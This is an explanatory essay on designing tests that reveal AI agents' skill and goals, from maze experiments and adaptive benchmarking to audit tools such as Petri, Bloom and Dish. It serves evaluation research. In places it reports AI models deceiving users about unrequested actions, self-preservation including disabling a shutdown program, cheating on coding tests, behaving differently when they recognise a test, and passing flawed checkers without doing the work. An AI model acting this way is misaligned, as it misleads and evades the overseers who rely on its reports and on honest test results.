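I(y; M, θ) = I(y; M) + I(y; θ | M).

Here I stands for the expected information from outcome y, M is the type of model and θ its parameters. One of their examples is a drug that slows an enzyme, either by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on (the substrate) or by attaching elsewhere on the enzyme. Both explanations may fit the early measurements, but they predict different reaction rates once the scientist adds a lot of substrate.

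For the mouse, M is the goal and θ is skill. Suppose a skilled mouse reaches its goal 95% of the time in an ordinary maze and a clumsy one 50% of the time, and a corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese in Maze B by chance on 10% of its runs. There is also a winding maze with the cheese in the corner, where a skilled mouse succeeds 95% of the time and a clumsy one 5%. The two goals are equally likely, as are the two skill levels.

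| Maze | Information about the goal | Information about skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheese in the corner | 0 | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits |
| B: cheese elsewhere | 0.32 bits | 0.10 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Winding maze, cheese in the corner | 0 | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits |

A search that maximises the total picks the winding maze, which reveals nothing about what the mouse wants. Knowing the mouse's skill makes a later run in Maze B easier to interpret, but the winding maze followed by Maze B still gives at most 0.38 bits about the goal, while two runs in Maze B give 0.47. Maximising the total worked best for Yuh and colleagues because they wanted to predict how a system would respond to new conditions, and those predictions also depend on the parameters.

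### Adaptive tests for language models

Most adaptive tests of language models measure ability on a continuous scale instead of comparing hypotheses. After each answer, they update the estimate of ability and choose the question with the highest Fisher information at that estimate.

Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann et al.) used this to follow six language models through training and checked whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. The table shows the average error in the predicted rank.

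| Method | 10 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, share correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random questions, ability from the item model | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive questions, ability from the item model | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

More than half of the improvement comes from how the item model scores the answers, and a tester can use that scoring without choosing questions adaptively. Adaptive choice contributes more to stability than the scoring does. With 100 questions, it cut the fluctuation between successive measurements to about a third of that seen with random questions, while the scoring alone made little difference.

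The number of questions need not be fixed. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once it reached a set precision, one model needed about 20 questions early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a larger system, ATLAS, from the results of over 3,000 language models. Its item model allows for lucky guesses. ATLAS picks each question at random from the five most informative, so that it doesn't rely on the same few. The test asks between 30 and 500 questions, stopping within that range once the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a chosen threshold. The next table uses the strictest threshold, 0.1. Ability runs from about −3 to 3, and the errors are averages relative to the full set of questions.

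| Benchmark | Questions ATLAS used | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random questions | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

Li and colleagues report that choosing questions adaptively reduced the number needed by up to 90%, and by more on HellaSwag, which has 5,600 questions. But random sampling achieves most of that reduction. For estimating plain accuracy, 41 to 70 adaptively chosen questions did about as well as 100 random ones, a reduction of 30% to 59%.

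The standard errors also look too small. If they were right, a threshold of 0.1 would mean an average error of about 0.08. On WinoGrande and HellaSwag, the average error was about twice that.

### Agents that act

Adaptive testing should be more useful for agents than for models that answer questions, because each agent task takes longer and costs more than a question. It also has less data to work with. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* notes that item models remain underexplored for software agents, whose past results are sparse.

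For their data-analysis agent, She and Lin had plenty of past results. With 200 of the benchmark's 519 questions, adaptive testing that modeled several kinds of ability estimated the overall pass rate with an average error of 1.03 percentage points, compared with 1.37 when it modeled a single ability and 1.79 for random questions. With only 50 questions, however, the single-ability version did worse than random choice, with an error of 6.46 points against 4.41.

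They nevertheless deployed fixed sets of questions, chosen to cover the range of difficulty. A fixed set of 200 had an error of 1.40 points. Every version of the agent answers the same questions, so developers can see exactly which results changed. The questions can also run in parallel. The full benchmark takes about three hours, whereas 200 ten-minute tasks run one after another would take 33 hours. Choosing tasks in batches would be a compromise, but tasks in the same batch would provide some overlapping information.

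Early choices are poor partly because the test starts without an estimate of the agent's ability. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) provides one for coding agents by treating ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold (the tools and instructions around it). If other agents have used each part, the sum gives an estimate for a new combination before it attempts any task. For 30 combinations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, this starting estimate was as accurate as one from about ten random tasks. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate no longer mattered.

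A full run of that benchmark's 500 tasks costs $350 to $500, so ten tasks cost $7 to $10. The head start saves little money here, but it would matter more for tasks that take hours.

### Programs that also write the tests

All these tests choose from existing questions. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) also uses a language model to create the questions. The model, o4-mini, divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as Markov chains or Taylor series, and wrote 8,529 problems with solutions.

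Scoring one capability takes about a hundred problems, so the program predicts some of the scores. It places the description of each capability on a two-dimensional map, with similar descriptions close together. It then uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth surface to scattered points, to estimate the scores of untested capabilities from those of their neighbours, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.

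The experiments compared two rules for choosing which capability to test next. One picks the capability with the most uncertain score, which also gives the highest expected information gain about the surface if all measurements are equally noisy. The other picks the capability that would most reduce the average uncertainty over the rest of the map. Both rules reduced prediction error at a similar rate, but the second reduced uncertainty faster.

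These rules are less adaptive than they seem, because the uncertainty in a Gaussian process with fixed settings depends on which capabilities the tester has scored, not on the scores themselves. A surprising failure therefore leads to no extra tests nearby unless it changes the settings when the program refits them. The smooth surface also makes it easy to miss a single capability where the model does much worse than on similar ones.

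Afkanpour and colleagues checked 180 of the problems by hand. The automatic checker had accepted 159, only one of which had a wrong solution, and rejected 21, of which 14 were fine. The accepted problems are therefore reliable, but many resembled one another, and some referred to earlier problems that the model under test would not be given.

The list of 78 capabilities was fixed before testing began, so the search could not discover any that were missing. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* invents new kinds of task during testing. Each comes with specific examples, which a program or a language model scores. However, it looks for interesting or surprising results rather than calculating which task would best separate stated hypotheses. A tester could combine the approaches by having a language model write environments and running only those with a high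 expected information gain. The same cycle can choose environments that reveal an agent's reward function.

### When the assumptions are wrong

The calculations are only as good as the priors and predictions behind them. The worst-case method of Abdulsamad and colleagues allows for errors in both. Besides raising likelihoods to a power α when it updates beliefs, it chooses levels by a more cautious measure of information. With α = 0.5 and two equally likely hypotheses, that measure is

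−log₂ Σ [ (√p₁(y) + √p₂(y)) / 2 ]²,

where the sum runs over the outcomes y, and p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities under the two hypotheses. Maze B scores 0.32 bits on this measure instead of 0.53.

The cautious measure does not protect against an outcome that the tester has wrongly called impossible. Suppose a cheese-seeking mouse gets the cheese in a maze 73% of the time, and the tester assumes a corner-seeking mouse never does. The maze's ordinary gain is slightly below Maze B's, but its cautious score is higher, at 0.40 bits, because none of the worst cases the method considers gives any probability to an outcome the tester has ruled out. If a corner-seeking mouse then happens to reach the cheese once, the tester will permanently rule out the correct explanation, that it seeks corners. It is safer to give every outcome at least a small probability.

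Choosing α means judging how far to trust the model, and the tester has to do this before seeing the data. If α is close to 0, every level looks uninformative.

### One scale for many abilities

Using a single ability score assumes that a better model is more likely to succeed on every question. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. Two of the models differed by only seven correct answers overall, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction.

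Luo and colleagues' item model puts language models and questions on a shared map and lowers the predicted chance of success as the distance between them grows. In one task about following directions, the questions formed two clusters, one containing the 145 questions with the answer "No" and the other the 105 with the answer "Yes". Some models apparently did better when a particular answer was right. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of this tendency from the scores, two models whose totals differed by 14 answers moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

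Scoring models on a single scale treats a tendency to answer "Yes" as competence, when it is a disposition. Adaptive testing can make the problem worse because different models answer different questions. If two equally capable models both lean towards "Yes", the one that happens to get mostly questions whose correct answer is "Yes" will look better.

A tester can measure several abilities at once. She and Lin got good results this way, but Hofmann and colleagues got worse results than with one scale per benchmark. Fitting more abilities requires more data, and Li and colleagues found that an earlier system, which estimated up to 15 abilities from 395 language models, fit very poorly. A tester with little data could instead balance the questions by subject and by correct answer.

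### Calibration data from older models

Item models are fitted to past agents' answers, and new agents may find different questions hard. Li and colleagues measured this effect on ARC, a set of science questions. They fitted the item model to language models released before May 2024 and tested it on 322 later ones. At the strictest threshold, the average error in the ability estimates rose from 0.084 to 0.126, and the error in the accuracy estimates rose from 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points. Holding out a whole family of models with a different architecture affected the ability estimates less, giving an error of 0.091.

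Recent data may be enough if the agent changes slowly. She and Lin's fixed set of 200 questions had about the same error when they based it on 14 runs from one day (1.41 points) as on four weeks of runs (1.40 points). They still recommend refitting after any major change to the agent and periodically running the full benchmark to measure the error.

A newly generated level has no past results. Ge and colleagues predict the difficulty of tasks without past results from their descriptions, solutions and tests. They measure how often the prediction ranks a solved attempt above an unsolved one, where guessing would score 50%. For new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, their method scored 84%, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used only each agent's average success rate. For SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that their method had not been trained on, its best score was 70%, compared with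 57% for the simpler method. This accuracy is enough to discard levels that are clearly too easy or too hard, but not to replace a few trial runs.

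## Environments that reveal what an agent is pursuing

An agent's goal is harder to test than its competence, because two goals can lead to the same behaviour in every ordinary level. Almost any maze will show that a mouse cannot navigate, but a mouse that pursues the corner instead of the intended goal can be identified only in a level where the two goals lead to different behaviour. A generator may produce such levels rarely or never.

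*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem experimental unidentifiability, a term from research on inferring goals from behaviour. It arises when an agent's behaviour so far is optimal under two goals that would call for different behaviour in some untested situation. Other pairs of goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation. For example, a mouse that cares only about cheese behaves the same whether a piece is worth 1 or 2 to it, so no maze can distinguish those two goals, and testers don't need to.

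### When moving the coin is not enough

When experimenters moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end of the level. This ruled out the coin as its goal but left at least two other possibilities. The agent might have learned to move right, or to go to the wall at the end of every level. In levels where that wall is solid, both goals lead to the same place.

The experimenters therefore built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It did so in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, which supports the hypothesis that its goal was to move right. But the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so a tester who looked only at those predictions would have picked the wrong goal.

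Sometimes the intended goal is unclear. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Training had rewarded colour and shape equally, so choosing the gem is a failure only if the designers meant the agent to look for lines.

An agent may also have no goal at all. The same paper compares how well two kinds of explanation fit the agent's path: it is heading for some square, or it is following a fixed rule with no destination. In a small grid world, one agent went to the square where the goal used to be, and its path was about 8 million times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. For an agent that got stuck after starting from an unfamiliar square, the calculation gave only a 7% probability that it was pursuing a goal. This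 comparison distinguishes the lost mouse from the corner-seeking one without the tester having to name the corner in advance, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

### Rare levels and regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when distinguishing levels are present during training but rare. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, and C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. Maze B, where a mouse can stay in the corner and earn 0 instead of 1, is C-distinguishing for any C below 1.

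If walls seal off the corner but not the cheese, every policy scores 0 on reaching the corner, so all policies are equally good for a corner-seeking mouse. The maze counts as distinguishing because at least one of those policies avoids the cheese. A real corner-seeking mouse might still wander into the cheese, so such levels are called "possibly" distinguishing.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average return is within ε of the maximum. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop without correcting it. If 90% of the levels it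 meets later are C-distinguishing with C = 0.5, its average return can be more than 0.45 below the maximum. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't show that it is likely.

The second theorem is about training that minimises the highest regret an adversary can find. If training gets within ε of the lowest possible value, the agent's average return on any mix of the available levels will be within ε of the best possible. This is because the adversary could have chosen that same mix, so the agent's regret on it cannot exceed the worst case. The guarantee weakens if the adversary is imperfect, or if different levels look the same to the agent, as the two T-shaped mazes did in the work by Beukman and colleagues.

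Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three grid worlds.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

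The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Agents trained on random levels learned the proxy goal unless the share was about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish.

The regret-based methods, prioritised level replay and ACCEL, usually picked distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when just 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which a program calculated by solving each level. It worked well in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

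Without such a program, ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests and did worse than training on random levels. It estimated regret as the highest return from any earlier attempt at the level minus the agent's current average return. If the agent now always opens one of a level's three chests and has never opened more, the estimated regret is 0, although a better agent could open two more. Levels with ten keys and three chests are especially prone to this error because an agent seldom opens all the chests by luck. The adversary therefore undervalued the levels that would have exposed the key-collecting agent.

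The adversary must also be able to reach distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits moved walls and the mouse but never the cheese, so it had no distinguishing levels to find or copy when the share of distinguishing levels was 0%. When one edit could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even at 0%.

### What the training results mean for testing

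These experiments measure how well agents perform after training, so they support only a limited claim about testing. If an agent pursues a proxy goal, a search for high regret can find distinguishing levels without anyone having to guess the proxy. If such levels make up 0.001% of the total, a tester drawing levels at random would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of including one. Searching for high regret requires a score that stays reliable in unusual levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume such a score is available.

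A search that finds no high-regret levels is harder to interpret. The mouse may be pursuing cheese, in which case distinguishing levels have no more regret than others and the search doesn't favour them. Or the mouse may be pursuing the corner, but the search never reached a maze that shows it. To check, a tester could train a second mouse with a reward for reaching the corner and run the same search on it. If the search doesn't expose the second mouse either, its failure to expose the first is only weak evidence that the first is pursuing cheese.

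Passing one distinguishing level doesn't show that an agent reliably pursues the intended goal. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, some of their better mouse agents fetched it from most squares but not all. A tester who tried only one of the squares where an agent succeeded would have overestimated how reliably it pursued the cheese.

### Goal recognition design

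If the tester can list the possible goals, they can also redesign the level so that the agent's first few moves reveal which one it is pursuing. Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced this problem in 2014 as goal recognition design. They measure a level by its worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of actions an agent can take before its goal becomes clear. For agents that always take a shortest path, this is the length of the longest opening sequence shared by shortest paths to two different goals.

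*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) gives the example of a robot that starts at (2,0), the middle of the bottom row of a grid. Its goal is either the top-left corner at (0,4) or the top-right corner at (4,4). Both corners are four moves up and two sideways, so the robot can go up four times without revealing which one is its goal. The worst-case distinctiveness is therefore 4.

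The designer can bring it down to 0 by blocking one move, from (2,0) to (2,1). The robot then has to start by going left or right, so its first move reveals which goal it is pursuing. Both goals are still six moves away.

The worst case can be much worse than the average. Each goal has 15 shortest paths in the original grid, and 10 of them begin with a move up. If the robot picks one of the 15 at random, it makes an average of 1.3 moves up before its first sideways move. For a tester who initially considers the two goals equally likely, the first move gives an average of 0.33 bits of information about the goal in the original grid and a full bit in the redesigned one.

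A tester who can watch the whole run will learn the robot's goal in either grid, because the robot ends up there. The redesign is most useful when steps take a lot of time or resources, when runs often end before the agent finishes, or when letting the agent reach its goal would be risky.

Finding the best change is slow because a program has to solve the level for every goal after every possible modification. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, trained a neural network to predict worst-case distinctiveness from a picture-like description of the level, then used its predictions to choose which squares to block. On 6-by-6 grids with up to 19 changes, their method took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for an exhaustive search. On 13-by-13 grids, exact methods hadn't finished a single level after an hour.

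The other difficulty is that few agents always take a shortest path. Kasumba and colleagues recorded people playing navigation games and tried to predict each move. Predictions that assumed shortest paths were right 71% of the time, while those from a model trained on other people's moves were right 84% of the time. The researchers then redesigned 30 levels using each prediction method and recruited 200 more people to play either the originals or a redesigned set. People heading for different goals shared the fewest moves in the levels based on the trained model, and those levels also made it easiest for an inference program to identify their goals.

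AI agents make odd moves too. A model trained on recordings of agents with known goals could help predict these moves, but if those agents differ from the target agent in other ways, they may make different mistakes.

### Choosing environments to infer a reward

Unlike goal recognition design, inverse reinforcement learning doesn't need a list of goals. It infers a reward function, which assigns a value to every situation, from an agent's behaviour. Researchers usually apply it to human experts in a single environment, which may not be enough to identify the reward function however long they watch. If three squares each offer a reward of 1 and earlier rewards are worth more, an expert will always go to the nearest square, so the recordings will contain almost no evidence about the other two.

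Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learning program choose where to watch the expert next. In each round, it picks an environment, observes the expert there and updates its beliefs about the reward. It makes the choice using Bayesian regret:

BR(T, π) = average over R of [V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)].

Here T is the environment and R is a reward function drawn from the program's current beliefs. V* is the best return possible under R, and the last term is the return of policy π under R. For each environment, the program finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret, which is the best compromise when the reward is unknown. It then picks the environment where this minimum regret is highest, which is why the method is called maximin.

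Suppose a mouse values either the cheese or the corner, and the program assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. In Maze A the cheese is in the corner, so one policy suits both rewards and the regret is 0. In Maze B the cheese is elsewhere and a run is long enough to reach only one of the two, so any policy will be wrong half the time. The lowest possible regret there is 0.5, so the program picks Maze B.

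In Maze C, the cheese is behind a wall. Going to the corner is the best compromise, and its regret is again 0 because no policy could have reached the cheese. But a tester could still learn something from whether the mouse heads for the corner. The rule doesn't count this evidence because it measures how much performance would be lost by not knowing the reward, rather than how much the behaviour would reveal. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it avoids using demonstrations to learn details that would never affect performance. Expected information gain is a better fit for a tester who only wants to know what the agent is pursuing.

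In one example, an expert moves through a maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and strips of lava worth −1. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value, so the expert goes to the nearest goal it can reach without touching lava. The program can add or remove obstacles but cannot move the goals or the lava. In the first maze, the expert revealed one goal. The program then chose two more mazes in which its current estimate of the rewards would do badly, and after three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Watching the expert in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random obstacles also failed to reveal all three, and some random mazes had no solution and so yielded no information.

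The researchers also tested a version for larger problems, using a continuous maze and three simulated robots. They gave each method 50 recordings of an expert, trained a new agent on the reward that the method inferred, and tested that agent in environments that did not appear in the recordings. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
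|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

The averages are 57 with selected environments, 51 with random ones and 37 with a single environment, so most of the improvement comes from variety. Selecting the environments clearly helped in the continuous maze, where more recordings from a single environment did not significantly improve the results. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments did about as well as selected ones.

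The method would take a lot of compute for large agents. The number of policies it has to train grows with the number of candidate environments times the square of the number of rounds, so 20 candidates and 10 rounds would take on the order of 2,000 training runs. It also assumes that the expert is close to optimal. A clumsy agent could seem to avoid a square that it merely has trouble reaching.

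### Audits written by language models

The possible goals of a language-model agent rarely fit on a short list, and nobody can calculate the best return it could achieve in an office or a software company. Testers therefore use other language models to write and run the scenarios. In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool of this kind, and applied it to 14 models with 111 seed instructions, which are short written descriptions of situations to explore, such as an agent discovering wrongdoing at work.

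Petri uses language models in three roles. The auditor turns the seed into a scenario and plays the user and any software tools. The target is the model under test. The judge reads the finished transcript and scores it on behaviours such as deceiving users, helping with misuse or taking drastic action without being asked. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, so it searches a tree of conversations. It chooses which branches to explore using its own judgement instead of visit counts and averages.

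People still write the seeds. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), they start with a broad list of possible behaviours and drop ideas that are redundant, unclear or unlikely to be informative. They try drafts on several models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and revise the seeds after reading the transcripts. The January 2026 version had 181 seeds. Using two auditors and three judges gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each target.

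Anthropic warns that these scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could bring out each behaviour. For example, Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models did. In the transcripts, it repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. This pattern is more informative than the score because it can help testers decide what to vary in the next test.

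Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe as a complement to Petri, measures one behaviour at a time. It has four stages:

1. A language model studies the tester's description of the behaviour and any examples.
2. It writes scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour.
3. A language model runs each scenario, playing the user and the tools, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
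4. A judge scores the behaviour from 1 to 10.

Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage under instructions, in 16 models, with three sets of 100 runs for each combination of behaviour and model. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs with a score of at least 7.

Bloom was also tested on models with known dispositions. A model was secretly instructed to show one of ten quirks and compared with the same model without the instruction. Bloom separated the two for every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

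The auditor, the model that plays the user, can matter as much as the scenario. For one quirk, the average scores of the quirky and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point when GPT-5 was the auditor, compared with about 6 points when other models were. A low elicitation rate may therefore reflect a weak auditor rather than a well-behaved target.

### Troubling cases and discriminating cases

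Petri and Bloom mostly search for troubling behaviour. Bloom's scenarios are designed to elicit it, and the conversation stops once the behaviour appears. Like other searches for failures, this can favour scenarios that reveal little about how one model differs from another. Suppose a quirky model shows the behaviour in 90% of runs of one scenario and an ordinary model shows it in 80%. In a second scenario, the figures are 60% and 5%. The first scenario elicits the behaviour more often, but each run provides only 0.01 bits of information about which model is being tested, compared with 0.28 bits in the second.

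Gupta and colleagues' experiment with quirks used models with known dispositions, which a search for discriminating scenarios would need. A tester could use these models to estimate each scenario's expected information gain. Gupta and colleagues found that results vary most from run to run in scenarios with middling scores, so those scenarios need extra repeats.

Even a clear case of bad behaviour may not reveal the agent's goal. Suppose an agent disables the program that is about to shut it down. It may be trying to keep running, or only to finish its task. A second scenario could announce the shutdown after the task is complete. An agent that only wanted to finish would then have no reason to interfere, so this scenario helps distinguish the two goals, as moving the cheese out of the corner does.

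### When the agent recognises the test

Many capable language models can tell when they are being tested, and some change their behaviour when they do. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises therefore cannot show whether the model behaves well everywhere or only when it thinks it is being tested, however many times the tester repeats it.

Suppose both kinds of model are equally likely at the start, and the second kind misbehaves in half of the scenarios it believes are real, while the first never does. The last column shows how many independent runs without misbehaviour are needed to reach odds of at least 20 to 1 in favour of the model being the first kind.

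| Share of tests the second model would recognise | Chance that it misbehaves in a run | Information from the first run | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.31 bits | 5 |
| Half | 25% | 0.14 bits | 11 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.03 bits | 59 |
| All | 0% | 0 | No number is enough |

The simplest measure of test recognition is how often the model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic tried to reduce these mentions in two ways. People rewrote the seeds with more concrete detail, and a second language model checked the auditor's actions and sent back any that seemed implausible to be rewritten. On Claude models, the median relative reduction in mentions was 21.7% with the rewritten seeds alone, 37.2% with the checker alone, and 47.3% with both. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic does not yet have firm evidence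 of how much the changes reduced this.

Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar, except that several models took less drastic action on their own initiative. The transcripts suggest this was because some models missed the opportunities for bad behaviour, which the auditor had introduced later and surrounded with routine material to make the scenarios realistic. A third explanation for good behaviour, then, is that the model never noticed the chance to behave badly. A tester can check for this by recording whether the model opened the relevant file or message.

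### A comparison with real use

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measure realism by showing a language-model judge one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asking which is the test. This method doesn't rely on what the target says. The realism win rate is the share of pairs the judge gets wrong. A judge that could only guess would produce a win rate of 50%.

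The audits were coding tasks with a test that no honest solution could pass, and the auditor told the target not to change the tests. The win rate was 4.6% with the standard version of Petri and 32.8% when the auditor could copy real system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), tool descriptions and codebases. The 25 real transcripts came from one researcher's own work, so the result may not apply to other kinds of use. Showing the judge each pair in both orders would help control for any preference for the second transcript.

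The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the task. This is some evidence against the idea that it behaved well only because it recognised the earlier audits. But even the improved audits could usually be distinguished from real use, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in an audit or in real use.

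Some situations look like tests however realistic the surroundings are. In a scenario where an agent learns it will be shut down and can prevent it, using real prompts and tools left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. Anthropic distinguishes clues in the surroundings, such as inconsistent tool results, from clues in the task itself, such as unusual authority or conflicting goals. A tester can remove the first kind, but the second may be what makes the level useful for telling agents' goals apart.

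Models also mistake real use for tests. When the judge in Kissane and colleagues' work compared real conversations containing harmful requests with ordinary ones, it tended to pick those with harmful requests as the tests. In a separate check, two Claude models mentioned being in a test in about 1% of their replies to real harmful requests. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might therefore also behave well in some real emergencies, but nobody should rely on that mistake.

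### Running audits inside real software

In May 2026 Anthropic announced a third version of Petri and handed its development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. The new version can use Bloom to study a chosen behaviour more closely. It also has an add-on called Dish, which Meridian Labs built with the UK AI Security Institute's red team, a group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems.

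Dish runs the target inside software that people use in practice, such as the coding tool Claude Code. The target gets the product's real system prompt and tool descriptions, so the auditor has less to invent, though it still makes up the results of most tool calls. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the software also adds details such as the date and the current folder, which can contradict the auditor's story. Dish detects these details and lets the auditor rewrite them.

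*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist et al., 2026) combines Dish with a search over the auditor's next action. The program generates several candidate actions and prompts a copy of the target model for ways to make each one more like real use. It then continues with the most realistic candidate. The search uses extra computation to make the scenario more convincing rather than longer.

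The copy of the target is a good critic because it probably notices the same clues as the target. But the search selects continuations that this copy finds realistic, so a high realism score from the same model may partly reflect that selection. A tester should therefore also have a different model compare the transcripts with real ones. The search also selects only for realism, so from several convincing continuations it may pick one in which every hypothesis predicts the same behaviour.

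## Building and checking test environments for language-model agents

A search can only pick good tests if its generator produces tests that work. A maze is fairly simple, but a test for an agent that edits code or handles refunds has more parts that can break. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, define such a test by four parts:

- an environment, with files, tools and data that the agent can read and change
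- an instruction that describes the task
- a checker, which is a program or a language model that decides whether a run succeeded
- a reference solution, which shows that the task is possible

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for agent benchmarks. An agent should complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the checker should pass a run if and only if the agent completed the task.

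| Part | Possible defect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A tool or software package is missing | Every agent fails |
| Environment | A file contains the answer | Agents pass without doing the work |
| Instruction | It omits a rule that the checker enforces | Capable agents fail |
| Checker | It accepts only one of several correct solutions | Capable agents fail |
| Checker | It looks at only part of the result | Careless agents pass |
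| Reference solution | It contains a mistake | Agents with the right answer fail |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a software task whose checker imports the function `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake. If the user wants the shortest walking route and the checker tests only the waypoints, an agent can pass with a driving route.

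An agent can sometimes pass a test by doing nothing. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined 146 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark that compares the database after an agent's run with the one the reference solution produces. In 24 tasks the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the comparison, and in 23 of those it gets full marks.

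Even a checker that is usually right can greatly reduce how much a tester learns from a run. A run in Maze B gives 0.53 bits of information about whether a mouse seeks the cheese or the corner. If the checker reports the wrong result in a fifth of runs, this falls to 0.17 bits.

### Why searches for failures collect broken tests

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 tests, of which 50 are broken and impossible to pass, and the target agent fails 10% of the other 950. A search that keeps every failed test will collect 50 broken tests and 95 sound ones, so 34% of its collection is broken. If a better agent fails only 2% of the sound tests, the broken share rises to 72%.

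OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern. Three experts had reviewed each of the 500 problems before the benchmark's release. OpenAI later had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). If the other 362 problems were all sound, only 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed.

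In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too.

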